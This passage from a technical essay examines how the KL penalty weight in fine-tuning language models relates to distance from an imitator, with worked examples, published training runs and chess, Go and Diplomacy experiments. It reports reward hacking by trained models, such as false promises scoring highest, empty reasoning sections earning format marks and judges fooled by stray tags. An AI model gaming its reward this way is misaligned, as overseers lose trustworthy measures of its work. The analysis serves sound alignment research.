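The last reply is to aim for a different distribution. The proposals give very different results in the customer-service example, where false promises scored highest.

| Target | Standard apology | Careful fix | False promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tilt, w = 1 | 44.8% | 50.5% | 4.7% |
| Ordinary tilt, w = 5 | 0.3% | 16.3% | 83.4% |
| Equal shares for scores of 1 or more, w = 1 | 30.7% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
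| Equal shares for scores of 1 or more, w = 5 | 0.8% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Shares proportional to score | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The two middle rows use the remedy of GX-Chen and colleagues. At w = 5 it helps, because a false promise gains nothing from scoring higher than a careful fix. At w = 1 it makes false promises seven times as common, because by design it cancels the low probability that the imitator gives them. The last row is the target that Sinha and colleagues reach by dividing rewards by frequency, without a KL penalty, and it does not depend on the imitator at all. Sinha and colleagues warn that more diversity can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward does not penalize them enough. These methods suit problems with a reliable checker, but with an unreliable scorer they remove the protection that made a moderate weight attractive.

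Another proposal keeps the rewards and replaces the penalty with forward KL, KL(p‖q), which has a reputation for preserving variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy still takes over when its lead in reward is large compared with β, because the combined share of all the others is at most β divided by that lead. In the flaw example at w = 1, the flaw's share is therefore at least 90%, compared with 2.2% under the usual penalty. Forward KL only penalizes making the imitator's usual outputs rarer. Making them all ten times rarer adds log 10, or 2.3 points, to the penalty and raises the average score by 9. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) reports that a different divergence preserved a broad range of solutions in mathematics and database queries. Those tasks reward correct solutions, so they don't test what happens when a rare mistake earns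 the highest score.

He et al. target the rare flaw more directly by applying the penalty only to the outputs that the main scorer rates suspiciously high compared with two other scorers, about 10% of each batch. This can work if the other scorers do not share the mistake. They also periodically reset the anchor policy to a recent copy of the model being trained, so that the penalty does not hold back further progress. Such a reset would be risky with an ordinary penalty on every output, because tilting an already tilted distribution adds the weights. A trainer who reached the optimum at w = 1, reset the anchor and trained again at w = 1 would end up at w = 2. In the flaw example, this raises the share of flawed replies from 2.2% to 99.8%, although the nominal weight is still 1.

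## The objection that the weight does not measure distance from imitation

Resetting the anchor can make a nominal weight of 1 understate how far a model has moved. Even with a fixed anchor, the distance a given weight produces depends on how much the scores vary.

### How distance grows with the weight

Taking logarithms in the definition of the tilted distribution and averaging over its outputs gives

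KL(p_w‖p) = w · E_w[r] − log Z

where E_w means the average under the tilted distribution. As w rises, log Z grows at the rate E_w[r], and E_w[r] itself grows at the rate Var_w[r], the variance of the score under the tilted distribution. The first term therefore grows at the rate E_w[r] + w · Var_w[r]. Subtracting the growth of log Z leaves

dKL/dw = w · Var_w[r]

Suppose the imitator's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting raises their mean by wσ² and leaves their variance at σ², so adding up the rate from 0 to w gives

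KL = w²σ²/2

At w = 1, the tuned policy's divergence from the imitator is 0.5 nats if σ is 1 and 8 nats if σ is 4. A typical output is about 1.6 times as likely under the tuned policy as under the imitator at 0.5 nats, and about 3,000 times as likely at 8 nats. An engineer would have to lower the weight to 0.25 to keep the model with σ = 4 within 0.5 nats.

The score's arbitrary units, which mattered in the customer-service example, also affect the distance. If someone regrades answers on a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the score's variance increases a hundredfold, and so does the distance when the weight is small.

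If the scores all lie between 0 and R, their variance can't exceed R²/4, so the distance from imitation can't exceed w²R²/8. With R = 1, this limit is 0.125 nats at w = 1 and 3.1 nats at w = 5, but the true distance can be anywhere below it.

### The same weight on different prompts

A pass/fail checker has the same units for every prompt, but the distance from imitation still varies enormously between prompts. The table uses a weight of 5 throughout.

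| Imitator's pass rate | Pass rate after tilting | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 99.3% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.51 |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 0.0006 |

At this weight, the largest departures from imitation occur on prompts of intermediate difficulty. On easy prompts there is little to change because the imitator already succeeds most of the time, and on nearly impossible ones the weight is too small to make the rare successes common.

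Many trainers also rescale the rewards separately for each prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train models on mathematics and code, the model writes several answers to a prompt. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) uses this formula with a KL penalty. The division rescales the reward but not the penalty, so the effective weight on the original reward is 1/(βσ), where σ is the standard deviation of rewards on that prompt.

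For a pass/fail reward, the spread is 0.5 when the model passes half the time and about 0.1 when it passes 1% or 99% of the time. A prompt at either extreme therefore gets five times the effective weight of one the model passes half the time. As the model improves from 50% to 99% on a prompt, the effective weight there rises fivefold even if β stays the same.

Dividing by the spread can also make distances more even. If scores are normally distributed and the trainer divides by the imitator's own spread, the tuned model ends up w²/2 nats from the imitator on every prompt. But a trivial difference in score then has a large effect on prompts where all the answers are about equally good. A trainer has to choose between giving a point of reward the same force on every prompt and aiming for the same distance on every prompt.

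### Long outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The KL divergence for a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). A drift of only 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured an average drift of 0.082 nats per token from the original model after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The paper calls this drift mild. At that rate, the drift over a 1,000-token reply would total 82 nats. This projection is rough because the paper measured drift on reference answers to a single task rather than on the tuned model's own writing, and it warns that drift on other tasks may be larger.

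The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the text, while the penalty builds up across its tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. For an exact tilt with a single final reward between 0 and R, the distance over the whole text is at most w²R²/8, whatever its length. Length matters more when rewards accumulate. If an agent makes 1,000 independent decisions, each with its own normally distributed reward, the distance is 1,000 times w²σ²/2. How the trainer computes the penalty also matters. If β multiplies the average divergence per token instead of the total, each nat is penalized a thousandth as much in a text of 1,000 tokens, unless the trainer scales down the reward as well.

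The distance a given weight produces also depends on how certain the imitator is, which varies within a text. Suppose one of two possible words scores 1 point higher than the other, and w = 1. If the imitator gives the two words equal probability, tilting raises the higher-scoring word to 73%, at a distance of 0.11 nats. If the imitator gives that word only a 0.1% chance, as it might after "the capital of France is", tilting raises it to 0.27%, at a distance of 0.001 nats.

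The penalty for forcing the word to appear every time would be 0.69 nats in the first case and 6.9 in the second. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this property, explaining that the usual penalty is large where the new model gives high probability to outputs that were unlikely under the old one.

### Coefficients and distances in training runs

In published training runs, the coefficient is only loosely related to the distance, although reports often state the coefficient and show the distance only in a plot. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model with 7 billion parameters in two stages, both with a KL coefficient of 0.001. It reports that the penalty in the second stage pulled the model strongly back toward the reference, and the KL divergence fell rapidly toward zero. Scores on a set of competition problems then barely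 improved. The developers set the coefficient to zero for the Skywork-OR1 reasoning models they released.

So the same coefficient that had let the model move away in the first stage brought it back in the second. A coefficient of 0.001 means a weight of 1,000, which would suggest nearly pure maximization. Even at that weight, the optimum can be close to the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, always solving it requires a departure of only log 2, or 0.7 nats, over the entire answer. But a model at that optimum would solve nearly every such problem, and this one did not.

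*Scaling Up RL* reports the opposite problem. The NVIDIA team trained a smaller model with a fixed coefficient of 0.0001, and the KL divergence sometimes spiked unexpectedly. In response, they reset the reference to a recent copy of the model. A reset returns the measured distance to zero without changing the model's behaviour, so later readings no longer measure the distance from the original imitator.

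Some developers use no penalty, which corresponds to an infinite weight. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows one such run of about a million training episodes, in which the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Training is finite and each step changes the model only a little, so a model trained with no penalty can still end up at a moderate distance from imitation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists four projects that left out the penalty and still got strong results. All four have the same nominal weight, so we can't tell from the weight which model moved furthest.

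The best example of equal coefficients leading to different distances comes from a much smaller model. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive film reviews. They did five runs with the same base model, reward function and coefficient, using the usual estimate of the KL penalty, which uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model happened to write. The rewards and distances still varied widely between runs, by chance alone. When they replaced the estimate with one that averages over every possible next token at each position, all five runs combined high rewards with reasonably low KL divergence.

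Implementation errors can also break the link between the weight and distance from imitation. Tang and Munos examined implementations of the penalty in open-source projects. In one, the penalty has no effect on average, whatever the value of β. Another, which matches the formula in the Skywork report, penalizes forward KL instead of reverse KL, so the target is no longer the exponential tilt. In Tang and Munos's test on mathematics problems, the forward-KL version gave about the same trade-off between reward and distance as the correct version, probably because the model stayed close to its starting point, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal.

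Some researchers instead use a model's performance to judge its distance from imitation. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) removed a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the same as Skywork's, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.4% to 54.0%. They took the small change as a sign that the model had not diverged much from its base. But two models can be equally accurate and write very differently, so only measuring the KL divergence could confirm this. The two projects also aren't comparable just because their coefficients match, since Skywork divided rewards by their spread and Han and colleagues did not.

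### Whether distance is what matters

A large KL divergence can be harmless. Suppose an imitator opens its letters with any of 1,000 greetings, all equally likely, and a tuned model always uses one of them. The divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but no customer would mind.

An agent can have a small divergence from an imitator and still be much more likely to cause a disaster. If the agent wipes a company's records on 1% of occasions, the imitator does so once in a million times, and the two otherwise behave identically, the divergence is only 0.08 nats. That is about the same as the single-token drift that *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* calls mild. Averaging over prompts can obscure even larger differences. A model that matches the imitator on 999 requests out of 1,000 and is 100 nats away on the last has an average divergence of 0.1 nats.

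For rare acts, the weight can be more informative than the distance. With rewards between 0 and 1, an exact tilt at w = 1 makes a one-in-a-million act at most 2.7 times as likely, and its distance from the imitator is at most 0.125 nats. A policy known only to be within 0.125 nats of the imitator could perform that act about 1.5% of the time, which is more than 5,000 times the tilt's maximum. This considerably weakens the objection for people who mainly worry about catastrophe, provided that the reward is bounded and the model really samples from the tilt.

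Distance is more relevant for people who want to preserve the imitator's ordinary abilities. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the KL divergence on a new task predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier skills, accounting for 96% of the variation. They measured forward KL, which increases when the tuned model becomes less likely to produce the original model's usual outputs, so it is a natural predictor of forgetting. But forward KL can be tiny even when the tuned model has started to produce terrible outputs on rare occasions.

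### Calibrating the weight by measurement

Defenders of the weight can reply that it doesn't need to mean the same thing in every set-up. Within one set-up, raising the weight of an exact tilt never brings the policy closer to the imitator, because neither w nor the variance in the formula for the rate of change is ever negative. An engineer can try several weights, measure the KL divergence at each and choose the one that gives the desired distance.

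The experiments mostly support this. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient on a summarization task and a dialogue task, and two training algorithms gave very similar relations between reward and KL divergence. Tang and Munos found that with larger coefficients, their model reached the same reward at a smaller distance. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, eight runs of one recipe with different random seeds ended between 0.071 and 0.093 nats per token, which is close enough for planning. The five film-review runs disagreed, which is a reason to repeat the measurement and check the estimator.

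The normal formula can also estimate the distance at untried weights. If the distance is 0.5 nats at a weight of 0.5, σ must be 2, and the distance at a weight of 1 should be 2 nats. The estimate fails when the variance changes as the weight increases. In the customer-service example, a distance of 0.15 nats at w = 1 would imply about 15 nats at w = 10, but even a policy that always makes the false promise is only 4.6 nats away. Underestimates are more dangerous. With the one-in-a-million flaw, the distance rises from 0.19 nats at w = 1 to 10 nats at w = 1.5, where the formula would predict 0.44. An engineer should therefore measure the distance at the weight the system will use.

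Those measurements apply to one base model, one scorer, one mix of prompts and one training procedure. A new scorer may spread its scores more widely, and a new group of users may ask questions on which the imitator is less certain. Longer training can also increase the distance, which nearly quadrupled in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* between an early checkpoint and the end of the same training recipe. Switching methods requires a new measurement too, because reinforcement learning and best-of-n can reach the same reward with different amounts of KL divergence.

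Calibration is least useful for situations the engineer did not sample. A team might set the guidance weight using short customer complaints, then let the same model handle week-long negotiations. It would not have measured how the scores vary in a negotiation or how far the departures from imitation add up over a week.

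## The objection that competition pushes the weight upward

Even a carefully calibrated weight limits risk only while the developer leaves it alone, and the objection is that competition will push developers to raise it. A higher weight improves measured performance at once, and the extra risk from each small increase looks negligible. A developer who declines the increase falls behind a rival who accepts it. An industry could drift into dangerous optimization this way even if every developer would have preferred to stop earlier.

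A commenter on Gillen's proposal to cap optimization argued that it will always be tempting to let an agent optimize a little more, because the added damage is small, and that people may recognize the threshold only after crossing it. The commenter concluded that developers would need some way to coordinate. Gillen agreed, but hoped that a cap calculated from the scorer's measured reliability would be less tempting to adjust than one picked by hand.

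Long tasks can tempt a developer to raise a weight that already looks high, because there is still plenty to gain. In the earlier pass/fail example, the success rate rises only from 94.3% at w = 5 to 97.8% at w = 6 and 99.2% at w = 7. But if an agent has to get 20 such steps right in a row, with the weight applied to each step, its chance of finishing the task rises from 31% to 64% to 85%. Under the earlier formulas, with rewards between 0 and 1, raising the weight by 0.1 raises the ceiling on rare acts by about 11%, and fifty such increases multiply it by 148.

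### What developers did with the penalty

The KL penalty offers a test, because removing it sets the nominal weight to infinity. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University among others, describes a system that trains language models to solve competition mathematics by writing out long chains of reasoning. The team dropped the penalty because they considered it unnecessary. They reasoned that training on human preferences is supposed to adjust a model without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns long reasoning moves far away in any case.

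This explains why a penalty might get in the way, but it doesn't show that the movement is harmless. The paper also doesn't measure how much removing the penalty helped. According to its results table, five other changes, such as filtering out problems that the model always or never solves, raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 50. DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same base model.

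Other projects did test the penalty. Zhang and colleagues' survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model describes ablations (training runs that leave out one component) from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project. These suggested that large-scale training may not need the penalty, and that the penalty severely limited growth in the length of the model's answers. Skywork-OR1's developers dropped the penalty after it held their model close to the reference and scores stalled. But two other projects in the survey, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept it and reported substantial gains. Light-R1's 14-billion-parameter model scored 74.0 on AIME 2024, against 69.7 for the DeepSeek model it started from, although part of that gain came from imitating worked solutions. The projects used different data and starting models, so comparing their scores can't show how much the penalty affected performance.

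DeepSeek, a large developer, states its coefficient in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) as 0.001, a nominal weight of 1,000. The paper also argues against staying close to people, on the grounds that models that copy human reasoning can do no better than the human examples and never explore superior ways of thinking that people don't use. Training raised the R1-Zero version's AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

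*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can work better. Its introduction raises the concern that the gap between open models and their closed rivals appears to be widening. The objection describes this kind of pressure, but the report doesn't connect it to the choice of penalty strength.

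DeepSeek also accepted slightly lower performance to fix a problem that people would have noticed. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, so the developers added a reward for keeping to one language when they trained R1. In the last stage of training, they used learned preference scores for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the score. Neither precaution relied on the KL coefficient, so a developer under pressure may limit optimization in ways that are not reflected in the weight.

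### When a penalty improves the score

In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to reason about images, with and without the penalty. Without it, the model learned faster and did better on a test of visual mathematics at most points in training. Later its performance began to decline, while the penalized model kept improving. The penalized model also did better on general benchmarks, and its performance fluctuated less. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting.

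The timing supports the objection from competition. Removing the penalty soon improved the skill that the team was training, but the harm appeared later and partly on other tests, so a developer in a hurry could see only the benefit.

Their remedy weakens the penalty on correct answers to hard problems. They multiply the coefficient for correct answers by 1 − exp(e · (d − 1)), where d is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that fail and e is about 2.718. The multiplier is 0.74 when half the attempts fail and 0.24 when 90% fail, so the effective weight rises about fourfold on problems that the model rarely solves. Together with a penalty on long wrong answers, this selective increase in weight raised the model's score on the visual mathematics test from 57.8 to 66.2 without reducing its general ability, as its scores on two general benchmarks also rose, from 54.1 to 61.3 and from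 47.6 to 48.9.

Two studies of spatial reasoning found that dropping the penalty hurt the skill they were training. In *SpatialThinker*, Batra, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer questions about where objects are in a picture. It averaged 71.9% without a penalty and 73.7% with a penalty coefficient of 0.01. The whole improvement came from questions about depth and distance, where the score rose from 72.5% to 76.3%. The score on two-dimensional questions went from 71.2% to 71.0%.

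*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie et al., 2025) reports that training without a penalty easily collapsed, and that a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. That is a good reason to keep a penalty, but a coefficient of 0.0001 means a nominal weight of 10,000, which is hardly moderate optimization. The models still exploited the reward. Some answers earned the marks for correct formatting with an empty reasoning section, and when the team began to reward length, some just repeated the formatting tags.

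These results suggest that competition doesn't always push the weight upward. A developer who wanted the best spatial-reasoning scores would have kept the penalty. Competition favours whichever weight does best on the tests that developers and customers look at. The danger is greatest when a higher weight causes harm that those tests don't measure.

### A reference that moves

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* looks at first like a case of restraint. The team kept its small penalty and argued that removing it mainly suits base models that nobody has yet trained on worked examples. Their own starting model could already write coherent reasoning, and they found that the penalty stabilized training and preserved variety. As training continued, however, the penalty began to dominate the objective and the model's progress slowed. The team's resets of the reference to more recent copies of the model were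 meant to prevent this as well. (Even the first reference was some distance from people, because it had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.)

A penalty with a moving reference limits how far the model moves between resets, but not how far it moves in total. If each round reaches its optimum, the weights add up, as in the earlier reset example. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states this in terms of the coefficient, with m rounds at β equivalent to one round at β/m against the original reference. In the customer-service example, if the trainer uses a weight of 1 and resets the reference after every round, the total weight after m such rounds is m.

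| Round | False promises | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original imitator (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.15 | 2.68 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.09 | 3.58 |

An engineer who watched only the distance from the current reference would never see more than 0.18 nats, and the last round would look the safest. The coefficient stays the same throughout, but the penalty in each round ties the model to whatever the previous round produced, and no longer to human behaviour.

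DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps while training R1-Zero, so the 10,400 training steps made up 26 rounds. If every round had reached its optimum, the coefficient of 0.001 would have been equivalent to about 0.00004 against the original model, or a nominal weight of 26,000. Real training probably stopped well short of each optimum, so 26,000 is the weight the stated coefficient would permit, not a measure of how far the model went.

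In theory, resets do less damage with a pass/fail reward, because even endless rounds would only bring the model closer to the imitator restricted to its correct answers. But sampling noise can make a correct answer nearly disappear. With a fixed reference, the penalty keeps pulling the model back toward that answer. After a reset, the penalty holds the model near a new reference in which the answer is already rare.

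Resets can also improve a model, which gives developers a good reason to move the reference that has nothing to do with evading a limit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize online posts using one reward model, and judged the results with another that stood in for human preferences. A model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1% of the time with resets. No fixed coefficient did as well as resets, though one of their other models gained nothing from them. They argue that long training between resets leads to behaviour on which the reward model is more accurate.

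### Explanations other than competition

Developers may have dropped the penalty because their scorers improved. DAPO removed the penalty and also replaced its reward model with a check of the final answer. An answer check makes fewer mistakes, so a high weight has fewer to amplify. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in training.

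Ackermann and colleagues tested both kinds of scorer on school mathematics problems. One was a rule that checked the answer and its format, and the other was a language model that acted as a judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models solved.

| Scorer | Model size (parameters) | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
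| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Before training, the larger model solved 37.5% of the problems, so optimizing for the judge without a penalty almost destroyed its ability to solve them. The judge had access to the correct answer, yet stray brackets and invented tags still fooled it. A developer who cared only about accuracy would drop the penalty when using the rule and keep it when using the judge. Ordinary engineering explains that pattern without competition between developers.

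The penalty is useful in other settings that lack a reliable check. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied models rewarded for signals such as their own certainty. A penalty coefficient of 0.005 slowed the growth of unwarranted certainty and the loss of variety under all four reward methods tested.

Some developers may also have rejected a faulty version of the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several ways of computing it while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. One common formula, which moves the model in a slightly wrong direction on average, always did worse than the correct versions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a related fault, in which the old formula could make an unlimited correction and destabilize training when the model was much less likely than the reference to write a particular word. DeepSeek fixed the formula. If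 such faults were the main reason for removing penalties, we should expect more developers to bring them back now that a fix is available.

Even if the penalty returns, it may not restore the link to human behaviour. DeepSeek also ignores some failed answers during training if the current model has moved too far from the version that wrote them. This rule keeps training stable from one batch to the next, but it allows any amount of drift over many batches. An outsider who read only that DeepSeek "limits KL divergence" could easily mistake the rule for a limit on the distance from human behaviour.

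### What would show that competition is the cause

The best evidence that competition pushes the weight upward would be a case where a developer weakened its penalty soon after a rival's release while keeping the same scorer, data and training method. Internal records could also settle the question if they showed that staff knew about a drawback and accepted it to keep up with rivals. A third test would compare developers under different amounts of competitive pressure. If competition is the cause, those with no rival to match should choose lower weights for the same task. It would also support the objection if developers removed penalties from systems with unreliable scorers after their own tests had shown harm.

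None of the reports above contains evidence of this kind. *DAPO* compares its results with DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek compares its own with those of closed rivals, but research teams make such comparisons whatever their reasons for choosing a coefficient. The experiments support the first step of the argument in some cases, since removing the penalty can raise scores, especially on tasks with checkable answers. They do not show developers knowingly accepting more danger, but a company has little reason to disclose that in a published report.

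### Whether disclosure or rules could hold the weight down

DAPO complains that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key details of how they trained their reasoning models. Publishing the coefficient alone would not help much. If a rule required a KL coefficient of at least 0.1, a developer could multiply every reward by 100 and get the same result as with a coefficient of 0.001 and the original rewards. It could also keep resetting the reference model. A useful disclosure would have to include the scale of the rewards, any rescaling for individual prompts, every change of reference model, and the measured divergence from one fixed model. Someone would also have to choose that fixed model, which is awkward when developers start from models that learned from other AI systems.

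Disclosing a risky practice can spread it as well as expose it. *DAPO* came with its training code, and later teams cited it as a reason to consider dropping the penalty. Several of those teams then tested the idea and published the drawbacks they found. Without the original disclosure, outsiders would have known less about the practice and its drawbacks.

A rule could instead limit the total change in behaviour from a fixed starting point. Developers would test how often a model commits specified harmful acts before and after tuning, and the rule would cap the increase. This would address the temptation to take small steps, because fifty increases of 11% would count as a single 148-fold increase. It would also bind rivals equally, at least within the same jurisdiction. But measuring the rarest acts takes millions of test samples, and anyone who can download a model can train it further.

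One option, based on Gillen's approach, is to tie the permitted weight to the scorer's audited accuracy. A developer who wanted to optimize harder would first have to build a better scorer, so some of the competitive effort would go into improving accuracy. The audit would have to test the scorer on the unusual outputs that a higher weight makes common.

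## Whether moderately tilted agents improve and stay human-like in games and driving

Games and driving simulators are good places to test a moderate weight because large datasets record what people did in the same situations. Researchers can train an imitator, push it toward higher scores by different amounts, and measure how well it performs and how often it does what a person did.

Pure imitation and pure optimization both have known faults in games. Maia, a family of chess programs, learns only to predict the moves of human players in a given rating band. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in the fastest games. Programs that learn by playing against themselves play less like humans. Three versions of the Go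 program KataGo, the best of them superhuman, chose the same move as human professionals only 35% to 43% of the time, while a program trained to imitate humans did so 58% of the time.

### Searching near an imitator

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, looks for the policy that maximizes

E[value] − λ · KL(policy‖anchor)

where the value is the expected result of the game and the anchor policy is an imitator. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, this is the usual penalized objective with λ as the KL coefficient, so the best policy is the imitator tilted with a weight of 1/λ.

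In a real game, the value of a move depends on what the other players do, so the program simulates each turn over several hundred rounds. In each round, every player draws a move from its current policy. The program then updates the average value of each available move against the moves the others drew, and tilts each player's imitator toward the moves with higher averages. The agent plays the average of its policies over all the rounds.

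The penalty limits how far the agent can move from the imitator. If results lie between 0 and D, copying the imitator scores at least 0 and incurs no penalty, so the best policy's penalty is at most D and its distance from the imitator is at most D/λ. With D = 1, that bound is 10 nats at λ = 0.1, but at λ = 0.001 it is 1,000 nats, which is too loose to restrict the agent much.

For chess and Go, the team used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that explores one line of play at a time. At each position, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

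Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, p(a) is its probability under the imitator, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves. The second term directs the search toward moves that people would consider, and it shrinks for each move as the search tries that move more often. The constant c sets the weight given to the imitator. After the search, the program plays each move with a probability proportional to n(a).

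Jacob and colleagues cite a proof by Grill and colleagues that this procedure approximately maximizes value minus a KL penalty, with λ close to c/√N. The team used 50 simulations per move, which makes λ about c/7. But the penalty is forward KL, KL(anchor‖policy), the reverse of the one in piKL. Setting the derivative of that objective to zero gives

policy(a) = p(a) · λ / (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. When λ is large compared with the differences in value, this is nearly the same as an exponential tilt. As in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million flaw, though, forward KL can let a rare move with an outstanding score take over. This can happen even when scores lie between 0 and 1. If the rare move scores 1, every other move scores 0 and λ is 0.5, its share is 50%, compared with about 7 in a million under the exponential tilt, so the ceiling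 on rare acts does not apply.

### Chess and Go

The chess experiment in the table used the Maia model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, and the Go experiment used an imitator trained on professional games. "Moves predicted" is how often the program's preferred move matched the person's. Win rates are against the imitator alone, with draws counting as half a win.

| c | 1/λ (approximate) | Chess: moves predicted | Chess: win rate | Go: moves predicted | Go: win rate |
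|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 0 | 53.2% | 50% | 57.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 7 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

At c = 2, the program wins nearly nine games in ten against the imitator and predicts people better than the imitator does. At c = 0.5, it is stronger still but predicts people worse than the imitator does. The gains in prediction at c = 2 are small, at 1.1 points in chess and 0.7 in Go, but the standard error is only about 0.1.

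Jacob and colleagues made both sides favour their likelier moves, to check whether search had won only by avoiding the unlikely moves that an imitator sometimes plays when it samples from its full distribution. At c = 2, search still won 86% of the chess games.

The improvement also extends beyond the single most likely move. With a smoothed version of the search policy at c = 2, the average log-probability of the moves that 1900-rated players chose rose by 0.022 nats, so the KL divergence from the players to the program fell by the same amount, even though the program had moved away from the imitator. An engineer who measured only the distance from the imitator would have mistaken this improvement for a loss of human-likeness.

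Maia's creators had earlier found that adding search made its predictions considerably worse, but they had used a standard chess engine's settings, so they could have missed the useful range.

### Why the middle can beat both ends

Chess players look ahead before they move. A model that imitates them has to predict the result of that planning from the position alone, and its predictions miss some of it. Adding a little search restores some of the planning, but too much finds moves that the person would not have found.

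The algebra of tilting makes this more precise. Let E_h be the average over the moves people actually choose. The average log-probability that a tilted imitator gives those moves is

E_h[log p_w] = E_h[log p] + w · E_h[Q] − log Z

As w rises, log Z grows at the rate E_w[Q], so the whole expression grows at the rate

E_h[Q] − E_w[Q]

Raising the guidance weight w improves prediction of human behavior as long as people score higher on average than the tilted agent. Some tilting therefore helps whenever people outscore the untilted imitator. The agent's average score rises with w, so prediction is best at the weight where the agent scores the same as the people it copies. Raising w further makes the agent less human-like.

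For example, suppose strong players choose a certain move half the time, their imitator gives it a 40% chance, and the move is worth 0.1 more than the only alternative. With a weight of about 4, the agent plays the move half the time, as the players do. With a weight of 20, it plays the move 83% of the time.

The chess results fit this explanation. The best setting improved prediction by 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 points for those around 1500, and 1.1 points for those around 1900. Stronger players presumably plan more, so a model that imitates them can miss more of their planning. For the 1900 group, the gain from search was also larger when players had more time to think. It was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games that gave each player 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, although the second estimate is less certain because there were fewer of those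 games.

So a middle setting can bring an imitator up to the level of the people it copies without making it less human-like. But the best value of c was 5 for the weaker groups and 2 for the 1900 group, so even within chess, no single setting was best for every group of players.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and a player who gets no help from others rarely wins. Jacob and colleagues studied the version in which players can't send messages. Scores range from 0 to 100%, and seven equally skilled players would average 14.3%. The table shows how one piKL agent scored against six copies of the imitator.

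| λ | Nominal weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 49.7% |
| 0 | Infinite | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator and scored well above it. At λ = 0.001, it had the highest score and lost some of that accuracy, but it still predicted people about 6% better than search without a penalty. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than the imitator.

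One turn seldom changes the expected result of a game by much, so these weights are more moderate than they look. If two sets of orders differ by 0.01 in expected score, a weight of 10 changes the odds between them by a factor of only 1.1, while a weight of 1,000 changes them by a factor of 22,000.

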